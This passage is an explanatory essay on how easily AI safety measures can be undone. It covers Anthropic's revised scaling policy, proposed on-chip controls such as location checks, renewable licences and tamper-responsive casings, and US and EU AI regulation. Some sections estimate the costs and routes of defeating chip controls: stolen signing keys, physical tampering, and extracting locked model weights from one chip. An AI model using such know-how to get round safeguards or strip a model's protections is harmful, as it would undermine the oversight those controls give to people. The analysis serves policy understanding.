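A company can also promise the public that it will hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic did so in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of ability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause a model's training or delay its release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

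Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic can change the policy without any outsider's consent. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic had already made smaller changes this way. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.

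Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible without help from governments, which have moved slowly.

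Another argument is that the thresholds did not work as planned. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a pause on such uncertain grounds would probably look like a false alarm. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

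The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
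| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own highly capable models match them |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard, for models of any ability, that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic decides for itself whether any of these situations has arisen.

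### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. In an earlier online exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause, saying the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Others in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* say that people made career decisions based on the policy.

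Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't accept similar limits. He accepts that the company gave many people a different impression. He also thinks rigid promises are risky in a fast-changing field, because a company may end up bound to something that no longer helps safety.

The escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but doesn't fully answer it. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Zvi points out that under version 3 Anthropic is willing to cross such a threshold first. That is a much wider permission than the old clause gave.

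Some critics of the broken promise still think Anthropic was right to abandon it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but wants the company to answer for breaking its word. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They worry more that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

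A developer that withdraws a promise therefore mostly loses trust, which is hard to measure. In November 2026 scientists, lawyers and technology executives signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the February change and published its reasons. Despite the loss of trust, the company was able to list on the stock market in November.

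Soon afterwards Anthropic delayed training a model, though it had not promised to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

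Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the essay in which Amodei announced these steps but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes, although it can't recover the weeks it has already given up. In April, Zvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Amodei says the six-week pause is costly, but it is short compared with the years Lifland has in mind.

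## Controls built into chips

A developer can withdraw a promise, and a filter on its servers doesn't restrict someone who has stolen the model's weights. Controls built into chips are harder to get around because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. If every chip had its own lock, someone who wanted 10,000 unlocked chips might have to unlock each one separately.

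Most of these controls are still proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, argues for building controls into data-centre chips used for AI. Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised applications, and some multiplayer games use a security chip to prevent cheating.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in a casing with a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which can see the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a training run stayed below some amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block the AI chip when the chip's owner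 breaks a rule.

### Location verification

A location check works by timing a message. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Anything that slows the reply makes the chip look farther away, so an owner can't use delays to make a distant chip appear close. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

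Real connections add their own delays, which limits the precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the nearest Malaysian city.

Location checks are among the cheapest chip controls to install. According to rebuilding.tech's policy memo *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, sellers could introduce them with little delay because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. The main expense would be writing the code and running the servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners could use the results to show that their chips have stayed where they should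 be, which would make it easier to comply with export rules.

Smugglers and their customers have the most reason to remove a location check. If the check only reports a chip's location, they can stop the chip from replying and it will still work. The missing replies would alert the seller, but by then the chip may be in another country. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter version, in which a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is near a trusted landmark. To get around that version, smugglers would need a flaw in the check, a stolen key or physical changes to the chip.

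### Licences that a chip must renew

An operating licence lets a chip run for a limited time and must then be renewed. The manufacturer or a regulator issues the licence as a digital key, and a security module on the chip checks the key and blocks the chip once the key expires. If the issuer learns that the chip was smuggled, or the owner refuses a required inspection, the issuer doesn't send a new key. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software and says that some companies already sell hardware with such licences.

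In a related proposal, Petrie and colleagues would block any chip that hasn't installed a firmware update for a set period, such as three months. A smuggled chip with a three-month licence would work for up to three months after its last renewal. If the issuer discovered the smuggling at a random moment in that period, the chip would keep working for about six more weeks on average. A shorter period would cut chips off sooner but make their owners more dependent on the issuer. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 40,000 renewals a year at three months and 520,000 at one week.

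CNAS thinks manufacturers could add simple licences to exported chips through a firmware update, so an early version could come quickly. It estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to make the licences secure against a serious opponent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends not waiting for a full flexHEG before developing such licences, which can work without a constant internet connection.

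Smugglers would want to remove a licence requirement, and so might lawful owners who feared that a foreign government would refuse to renew their licences. They would have to disable the security module or obtain the issuer's signing key, which would let them write licences for every chip that accepts that key. The issuer can easily undo the control by issuing licences that never expire.

### Limits set in firmware

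Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Many chips only run firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and some also block a return to older versions. A manufacturer could use firmware to limit how much computing a chip does, how fast it exchanges data or which other chips it works with. These limits would mainly affect the training of large models, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange data.

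The rebuilding.tech memo suggests selling chips in fixed sets that can't join up with other chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how encryption could enforce this:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor on each chip looks up the public keys of the permitted partners, or asks an outside authority to approve them.
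3. It creates a random key for its chip's outgoing data and sends that key to the partners in a form that only they can decrypt.
4. The chip encrypts everything it sends, so a chip outside the set receives data it can't read.

In a firmware version, a small processor already on the chip or its network card would do this work.

Encryption takes up some of the system's capacity. Petrie and Aarne estimate the share for Nvidia's H100 chip as

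share = bytes sent per second × operations per byte / operations the chip can do per second.

If encryption takes 75 operations per byte and a chip performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, encrypting only the slower link to the wider network would use 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing capacity. Encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips, which carry 900 billion bytes a second, would use about 3 per cent, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory would use about 11 per cent. One rough guess is that AI companies would accept an overhead of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if their most senior decision-makers were committed. Special encryption circuits would lower the overhead, but a manufacturer would have to add them to a new design.

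A company that wanted to train a larger model than the rules allow would have a reason to remove such limits, but it couldn't install its own firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne caution that the signature check doesn't fully withstand physical attack. Customers or a government might also press the manufacturer to remove the limit, which it can do on every chip by signing a new version of the firmware.

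### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive casings

All these controls assume that the owner can't tamper with the hardware, which is a poor assumption on current chips. Some chips offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it and lets an outsider confirm which software is running. CNAS notes that companies don't typically design commercial versions to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find serious flaws in similar protections that attackers can exploit without opening the device.

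Confidential computing also produces only a signed log, which an auditor can use to check how a company used its chips. The company can still run other software that leaves no such log.

A tamper-evident casing shows that somebody has opened it. Designers could borrow seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to break into a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Suppose an owner has opened a share s of the chips and an inspector examines k of them at random. If the inspector recognises every broken seal, the chance of missing them all is about

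(1 − s)ᵏ.

If the owner has opened 1,000 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines a sample of 50 will miss the tampering only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the owner has opened 100, the inspector will miss it 61 per cent of the time, and would need to examine about 300 chips to bring that down to 5 per cent. This arrangement suits a country or company that wants to show it is following the rules. It does little about smuggled chips, because the inspector doesn't know where they are.

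A tamper-responsive casing contains sensors that detect a break-in and trigger a response, such as wiping the chip's secret keys or blowing microscopic fuses inside the chip to destroy it. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary for any promise about future use, because a seal that only shows tampering wouldn't deter an owner who no longer cares about being caught.

Such casings are harder to build. The sensors may need a battery to keep working when the power is off. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the casing has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. False alarms would be expensive if they destroyed working chips, and repairs are difficult if nobody may open the casing. A manufacturer can put many chips in one casing to speed up the design, but then someone who breaks in reaches all of them.

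Banks and governments have used similar protection for small encryption devices for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the top rating under the American government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne expect that state attackers could probably defeat the best current casings, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

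### Models locked to particular chips

Chip controls could also protect a model's weights. In the version Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, the developer trains the model on flexHEG chips, which encrypt the weights before they leave the chips. Only approved chips have the decryption keys, and they decrypt the weights inside the sealed casing. The guarantee processor then ensures that the model runs only with its safeguards in place.

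A hospital or a foreign government could then run the model in its own building and keep its questions private, but could not remove the filters or fine-tune away the refusals. This would combine much of the privacy of an open-weight model with the developer's control over a closed one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a related case for building safety into the hardware instead of restricting who can use a model.

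To lock a model to approved chips, a developer needs chips with secure casings, a way to manage the keys, and enough approved chips to serve its customers. Someone who wants an unrestricted copy has to break into only one of these chips, because they can all decrypt the same weights, and extracted weights can run on ordinary hardware. The lock is therefore only as strong as the weakest casing among those chips. A location check or licence, by contrast, has to be removed from each chip that someone wants to use.

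### Freeing a cluster of 10,000 chips

Removing a control from n chips costs F + n × v, where F is a one-time cost and v is the cost per chip. In the invented example below, each chip is worth $30,000, and finding a flaw that a program can exploit costs $2 million. Opening the chips instead costs $500,000 for equipment and practice, plus $2,000 of work per chip.

| Way of removing the control | Cost per chip v | First 10,000 chips | Next 10,000 chips |
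|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a program can exploit | $1 | $2.01 million | $0.01 million |
| Physical work on each chip | $2,000 | $20.5 million | $20 million |
| Physical work, with one chip in ten destroyed | about $5,560 | $56.1 million | $55.6 million |

The last row assumes a tamper-responsive casing that destroys a share q of the chips. If each attempt costs w and each chip is worth P, a working unlocked chip costs

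v = (w + qP) / (1 − q).

If each attempt to remove the control costs $2,000 in work and has a 10% chance of ruining a $30,000 chip, ruined chips account for more than half of the average cost. A casing that sometimes destroys the chip could therefore deter removal even if most attempts succeed.

If the control adds 1 per cent to the price of each chip, installing it across the cluster costs $3 million. Removing it by physical work then costs about seven times as much, or about nineteen times as much with the destructive casing. Removing it through a flaw costs two-thirds as much as installation for the first cluster and a three-hundredth as much for the next. These ratios leave out the manufacturer's design costs, which it would spread over all the chips it sells.

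At four hours a chip, the physical work on 10,000 chips would also keep 20 technicians busy for a year, while newer chips come onto the market. But the $20.5 million cost is only 7 per cent of the cluster's value, and a buyer who can't get chips any other way might gladly pay it. Putting 72 chips in each casing would make the buyer's job easier, since there would be only 139 casings to open.

A model lock is weaker by the same figures, because someone who wants the weights only has to open one chip, for $502,000, instead of paying $20.5 million to unlock the whole cluster.

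Designers have to avoid secrets that every chip shares. Petrie and Aarne consider a casing that responds to a break-in by destroying the key to firmware the chip needs, which makes the chip unusable. But an attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The expensive casing would then add little protection.

A manufacturer can fix some flaws after selling the chips. If the security module only lets a chip run with up-to-date software, as CNAS proposes, owners have to install the fix to keep using their chips. This protects chips whose controls still work, but may not reach those on which someone has already disabled the update requirement. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in the silicon itself until the next chip design.

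### Why chips already sold are hard to control

A manufacturer can't redesign a chip that is already in a customer's data centre. It can offer new code or an extra component, but the owner has to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding a control:

| Where the control goes | Can it reach chips already sold? | Time and help needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Yes, if the owner runs it | Quickest, and outsiders can write it | Can't stop the owner from using other software |
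| Firmware | Yes, if the owner installs it | Fairly quick, but the manufacturer has to sign it | Relies on the chip's existing physical protection |
| An added or replaced component | Yes, with physical access | Quicker than a new chip design | Easier to separate from the chip |
| The chip or its circuit board | No | One to four years for all leading designs | Harder for outsiders to audit if it is spread through the chip |

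A firmware update could add a control to older chips, but an owner who doesn't want the control can decline the update. The chip will then keep working with the old version unless it already had a rule that stops it from working without regular updates. Smuggled chips are the least likely to receive an update or a visit from a technician.

New chips take years to replace old ones. Using an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for training leading models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Design work adds one to four years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. If growth in computing capacity slowed, old chips would stay competitive for longer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects a transition of several years in which older chips run with few or no guarantees.

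Old chips remain useful for smaller jobs long after that. The longest removal test in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours, so one chip could finish it in about a day and a half. A chip a third as fast would need a little over four days. Controls on new chips would therefore do almost nothing to stop people from stripping safeguards from open-weight models. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most compute-intensive AI work, unless developers also kept their models locked to approved chips.

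Their proposal has two further limits. A country that can make its own AI chips can leave the system by making chips without the controls. And a guarantee processor can't detect what people do with a result. If somebody uses a model to look for security flaws in a computer system, the calculations may be the same whether they mean to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### The dispute over shut-off switches

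A chip that stops working without a licence lets someone other than its owner turn it off. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rejects this idea in its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in switch would be a "gift to hackers", because anyone who gained control of it could disable equipment around the world. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. Foreign customers would also lose trust in American technology if they thought Washington could disable what they had bought.

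Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government back door undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe remotely, because those owners choose to use the feature. It does not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

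Before the post appeared, CNAS had argued that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Buyers would know about the licences, and manufacturers would put them mainly on data-centre chips, so most scanners and cars should be unaffected. Petrie and colleagues would publish their design so that anyone could inspect it, and could require several states to approve any change to the rules. They would also keep the part that destroys a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

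These replies mostly deal with the objection to secret back doors, but the key used to sign licences is still a single point of failure. Its holder can stop every chip by refusing to renew licences, and a thief who stole it could unlock every chip. If the issuer's system failed and expiry dates were evenly spread, a third of chips on three-month licences would stop within a month.

Dividing the key among several holders would reduce the risk of theft. If each of five holders independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing its part to a thief, and any three can approve a licence, the chance that a thief gets enough parts is about 0.1 per cent, against 5 per cent for a single holder. By the same arithmetic, the system would also be less likely to stall because holders were unavailable. Real failures may not be independent, though, and dividing the key doesn't protect against a mistake in the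 module's own code, which was part of the problem with Clipper.

Governments could avoid the dispute by using chips only to verify what their owners do. Petrie and colleagues argue that this design would give a state no new power of coercion. The state would also be unable to stop a smuggled chip, which is one of the main things supporters of licences want.

### The Chip Security Act and the first location checks

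By late 2026, American lawmakers had focused on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to detect when someone has diverted an exported AI chip to a forbidden country. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad.

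The bill defines this mechanism broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware, physical security and periodic inspections at the buyer's site. The department could therefore satisfy the law without any change to the chips. Because the bill calls for techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, it is unlikely to force manufacturers to develop new casings or guarantee processors. Rehman objects that owners may know when periodic inspections are coming, which would give them time to move chips first.

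The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

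In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the three measures. They are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

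Nvidia has begun to check chip locations before the law requires it. It announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The tool is free. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 chips and combines data from their servers with the time messages take to arrive.

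Fleet Intelligence is easy to install because it is software that works on chips customers already have. It should also be easy to remove, since a machine's owner can easily change or replace software. A cloud company has a reason to leave the tool running, because it needs to keep buying from Nvidia, which could notice if the reports stopped. A smuggler who already has the chips and doesn't expect to buy more from Nvidia has no such reason.

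## Government licensing and export rules

Nvidia's location checks matter because the American government bans the sale of certain chips to certain countries. If it lifted the ban, the checks would have nothing to enforce. A government can undo export rules, or licensing requirements for AI developers, without changing any chip or model. The difficulty is mostly political and depends on how many people have to agree.

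### What a licensing regime does

Under a licensing system, a company needs a permit before it trains or releases a model above some threshold of ability or computing power. The regulator or its approved testers check the model for dangerous abilities and test its safeguards. The regulator can then grant the permit, attach conditions or block the release. An export licence covers only a particular product going to a particular foreign buyer.

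Setting up such a regime takes legal authority, a workable threshold, reliable tests and people who can run them. A government can undo it by repealing the rule, but it can also leave the rule in place and stop enforcing it, raise the threshold until no model qualifies, or let the regulator run short of staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes staff losses at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three American bodies responsible for setting up a new testing process for AI models. The Trump administration had already cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed taking another $700 million from its budget.

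### Four legal forms

In the United States, the steps needed to repeal a rule depend on its legal form:

| Form | Steps to create it | Steps to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs it | The same president or a later one signs another |
| Agency rule | The agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and gives reasons for the final version | The agency usually repeats those steps, or Congress and the president strike down a recent rule |
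| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass it, usually with 60 of 100 senators needed to end debate, and the president signs | Congress and the president repeat those steps |
| Treaty | Governments negotiate it, two-thirds of the senators voting approve, and the president ratifies it | The president gives notice, often some months ahead |

An agency that drops a rule has to give reasons that will satisfy a court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration because the administration had not adequately explained why it was dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some of these requirements to help it keep up with the technology, but the regulator's rules would then also be easier to withdraw.

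Treaties are the hardest of the four to create but not the hardest to undo. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later without a vote in Congress. Lawyers still disagree about whether a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress. The larger deterrent to leaving is that other countries may then drop their own limits.

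### The American reversals of 2025

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The AI Diffusion Rule lasted even less time. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to limit how many advanced chips each country could buy. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the list of controlled exports. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May, but on 13 May the department announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The department could withdraw the rule almost as easily as a president can revoke an executive order, because export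 rules are largely exempt from the usual public consultation.

Some of the work started under the 2023 order continued after the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had created an AI Safety Institute soon after Biden signed the order. The new administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it still tests models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that a new order, signed in June 2026, gave agencies some tasks similar to those in the revoked one. The government took 16 months after the revocation to assign such tasks again.

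Repealing the Diffusion Rule also left the export list without a category for model weights. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two AI models in 2026, it had to rely on powers that were poorly suited to the case.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has been harder to undo. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, after the EU scrambled to modify it to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An election in one country, even a large one, isn't enough to repeal it, because the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, would have to agree.

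Delaying the Act's rules is easier than repealing them, because the Act takes effect in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect that same month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A postponement requires the same procedure as a repeal, but it attracts less opposition, because companies that are not ready want more time and few people are relying on the rule yet.

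The European Commission can weaken the EU AI Act without a vote, because it chooses which model developers to investigate. National regulators can't step in when it declines to act, since only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### The June 2026 order and the letter to Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern that it would hold back innovation. The framework covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified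 tests to decide which models qualify. Under a separate clause, nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

Ten days later the government used a different power. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which was open to the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both versions for everyone that night.

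*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that one letter was enough because export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once, with no draft rule or public comment. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

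The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release. The government could reply that users can collect many answers and train a copy of the model on them, but export rules don't treat sharing the ready-to-run form of a program with a foreigner as a release, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the original code. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

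The dispute ended a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The control had lasted 18 days. Its removal does not prevent the department from sending another letter.

The order's effects have outlasted it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers and computing power for its research. DW reports that Lutnick's letter linked the end of the restrictions to commitments by the company.

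### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of to everyone as planned. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the letter to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank generally friendlier to the technology industry, reached much the same view before the approval.

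Just Security had rightly pointed out that the president couldn't lawfully have created a compulsory licence by executive order without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their releases without a court ruling, so the lack of a formal licence gave them little practical freedom.

This makes the system equally quick to install and remove. It depends on companies believing that the government will act against any that refuse. A new president or Commerce Secretary could end it by making clear that they won't act, and there would be no repeal for anyone to challenge. Outsiders might not notice, because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished it in August but hadn't released it by September. *The Many Open Questions About the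 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October.

The administration has since added public pledges. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, dates both the accord and a second order to 29 September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments of the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). By 31 December, each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

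A single person could undo most of this:

| Measure | Who could undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The June executive order | The president | By signing another order |
| A model's place in the testing framework | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | By deciding that the model falls below the threshold |
| A licence requirement for a named model | The Commerce Secretary | By sending a letter, as on 30 June |
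| A company's pledges under the accord | The head of that company | By ceasing to comply |

### Three bills in Congress

A statute would be harder to remove. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

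Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside the companies, hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the regulator limit how fast a model's abilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

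Congress would have to vote to repeal any of these laws, but one official could still weaken them. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block an unacceptably dangerous model, but a secretary who opposed the law could decline to do so. The MONITOR Act would be harder to weaken this way because it requires approval before a model is released, so an understaffed or idle regulator would delay the release rather than let the model through. A hostile secretary could still approve every model, but would have to put their name to each approval.

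The FRONTIER Act has already changed considerably. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the original bill on 23 July with sponsors from both parties (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says this version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, a Republican, is no longer formally a sponsor.

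A single federal law that overrides state law can remove many states' AI rules at once. Without one, a developer that operates nationwide still has to follow the strictest state's rules, even if Congress repeals the federal ones. Any developer that sells in Europe has to follow the AI Act in either case. CSIS sees signs of agreement across jurisdictions on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and a requirement that several governments impose separately is harder to remove than one imposed by a single government.

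### How long policies last

Political scientists have measured how long American policies survive, though not for AI. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower tracked executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. She found that an order's survival depends partly on how it was made and partly on later politics, including how far the sitting president's views are from those of the president who signed it. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order fits that pattern.

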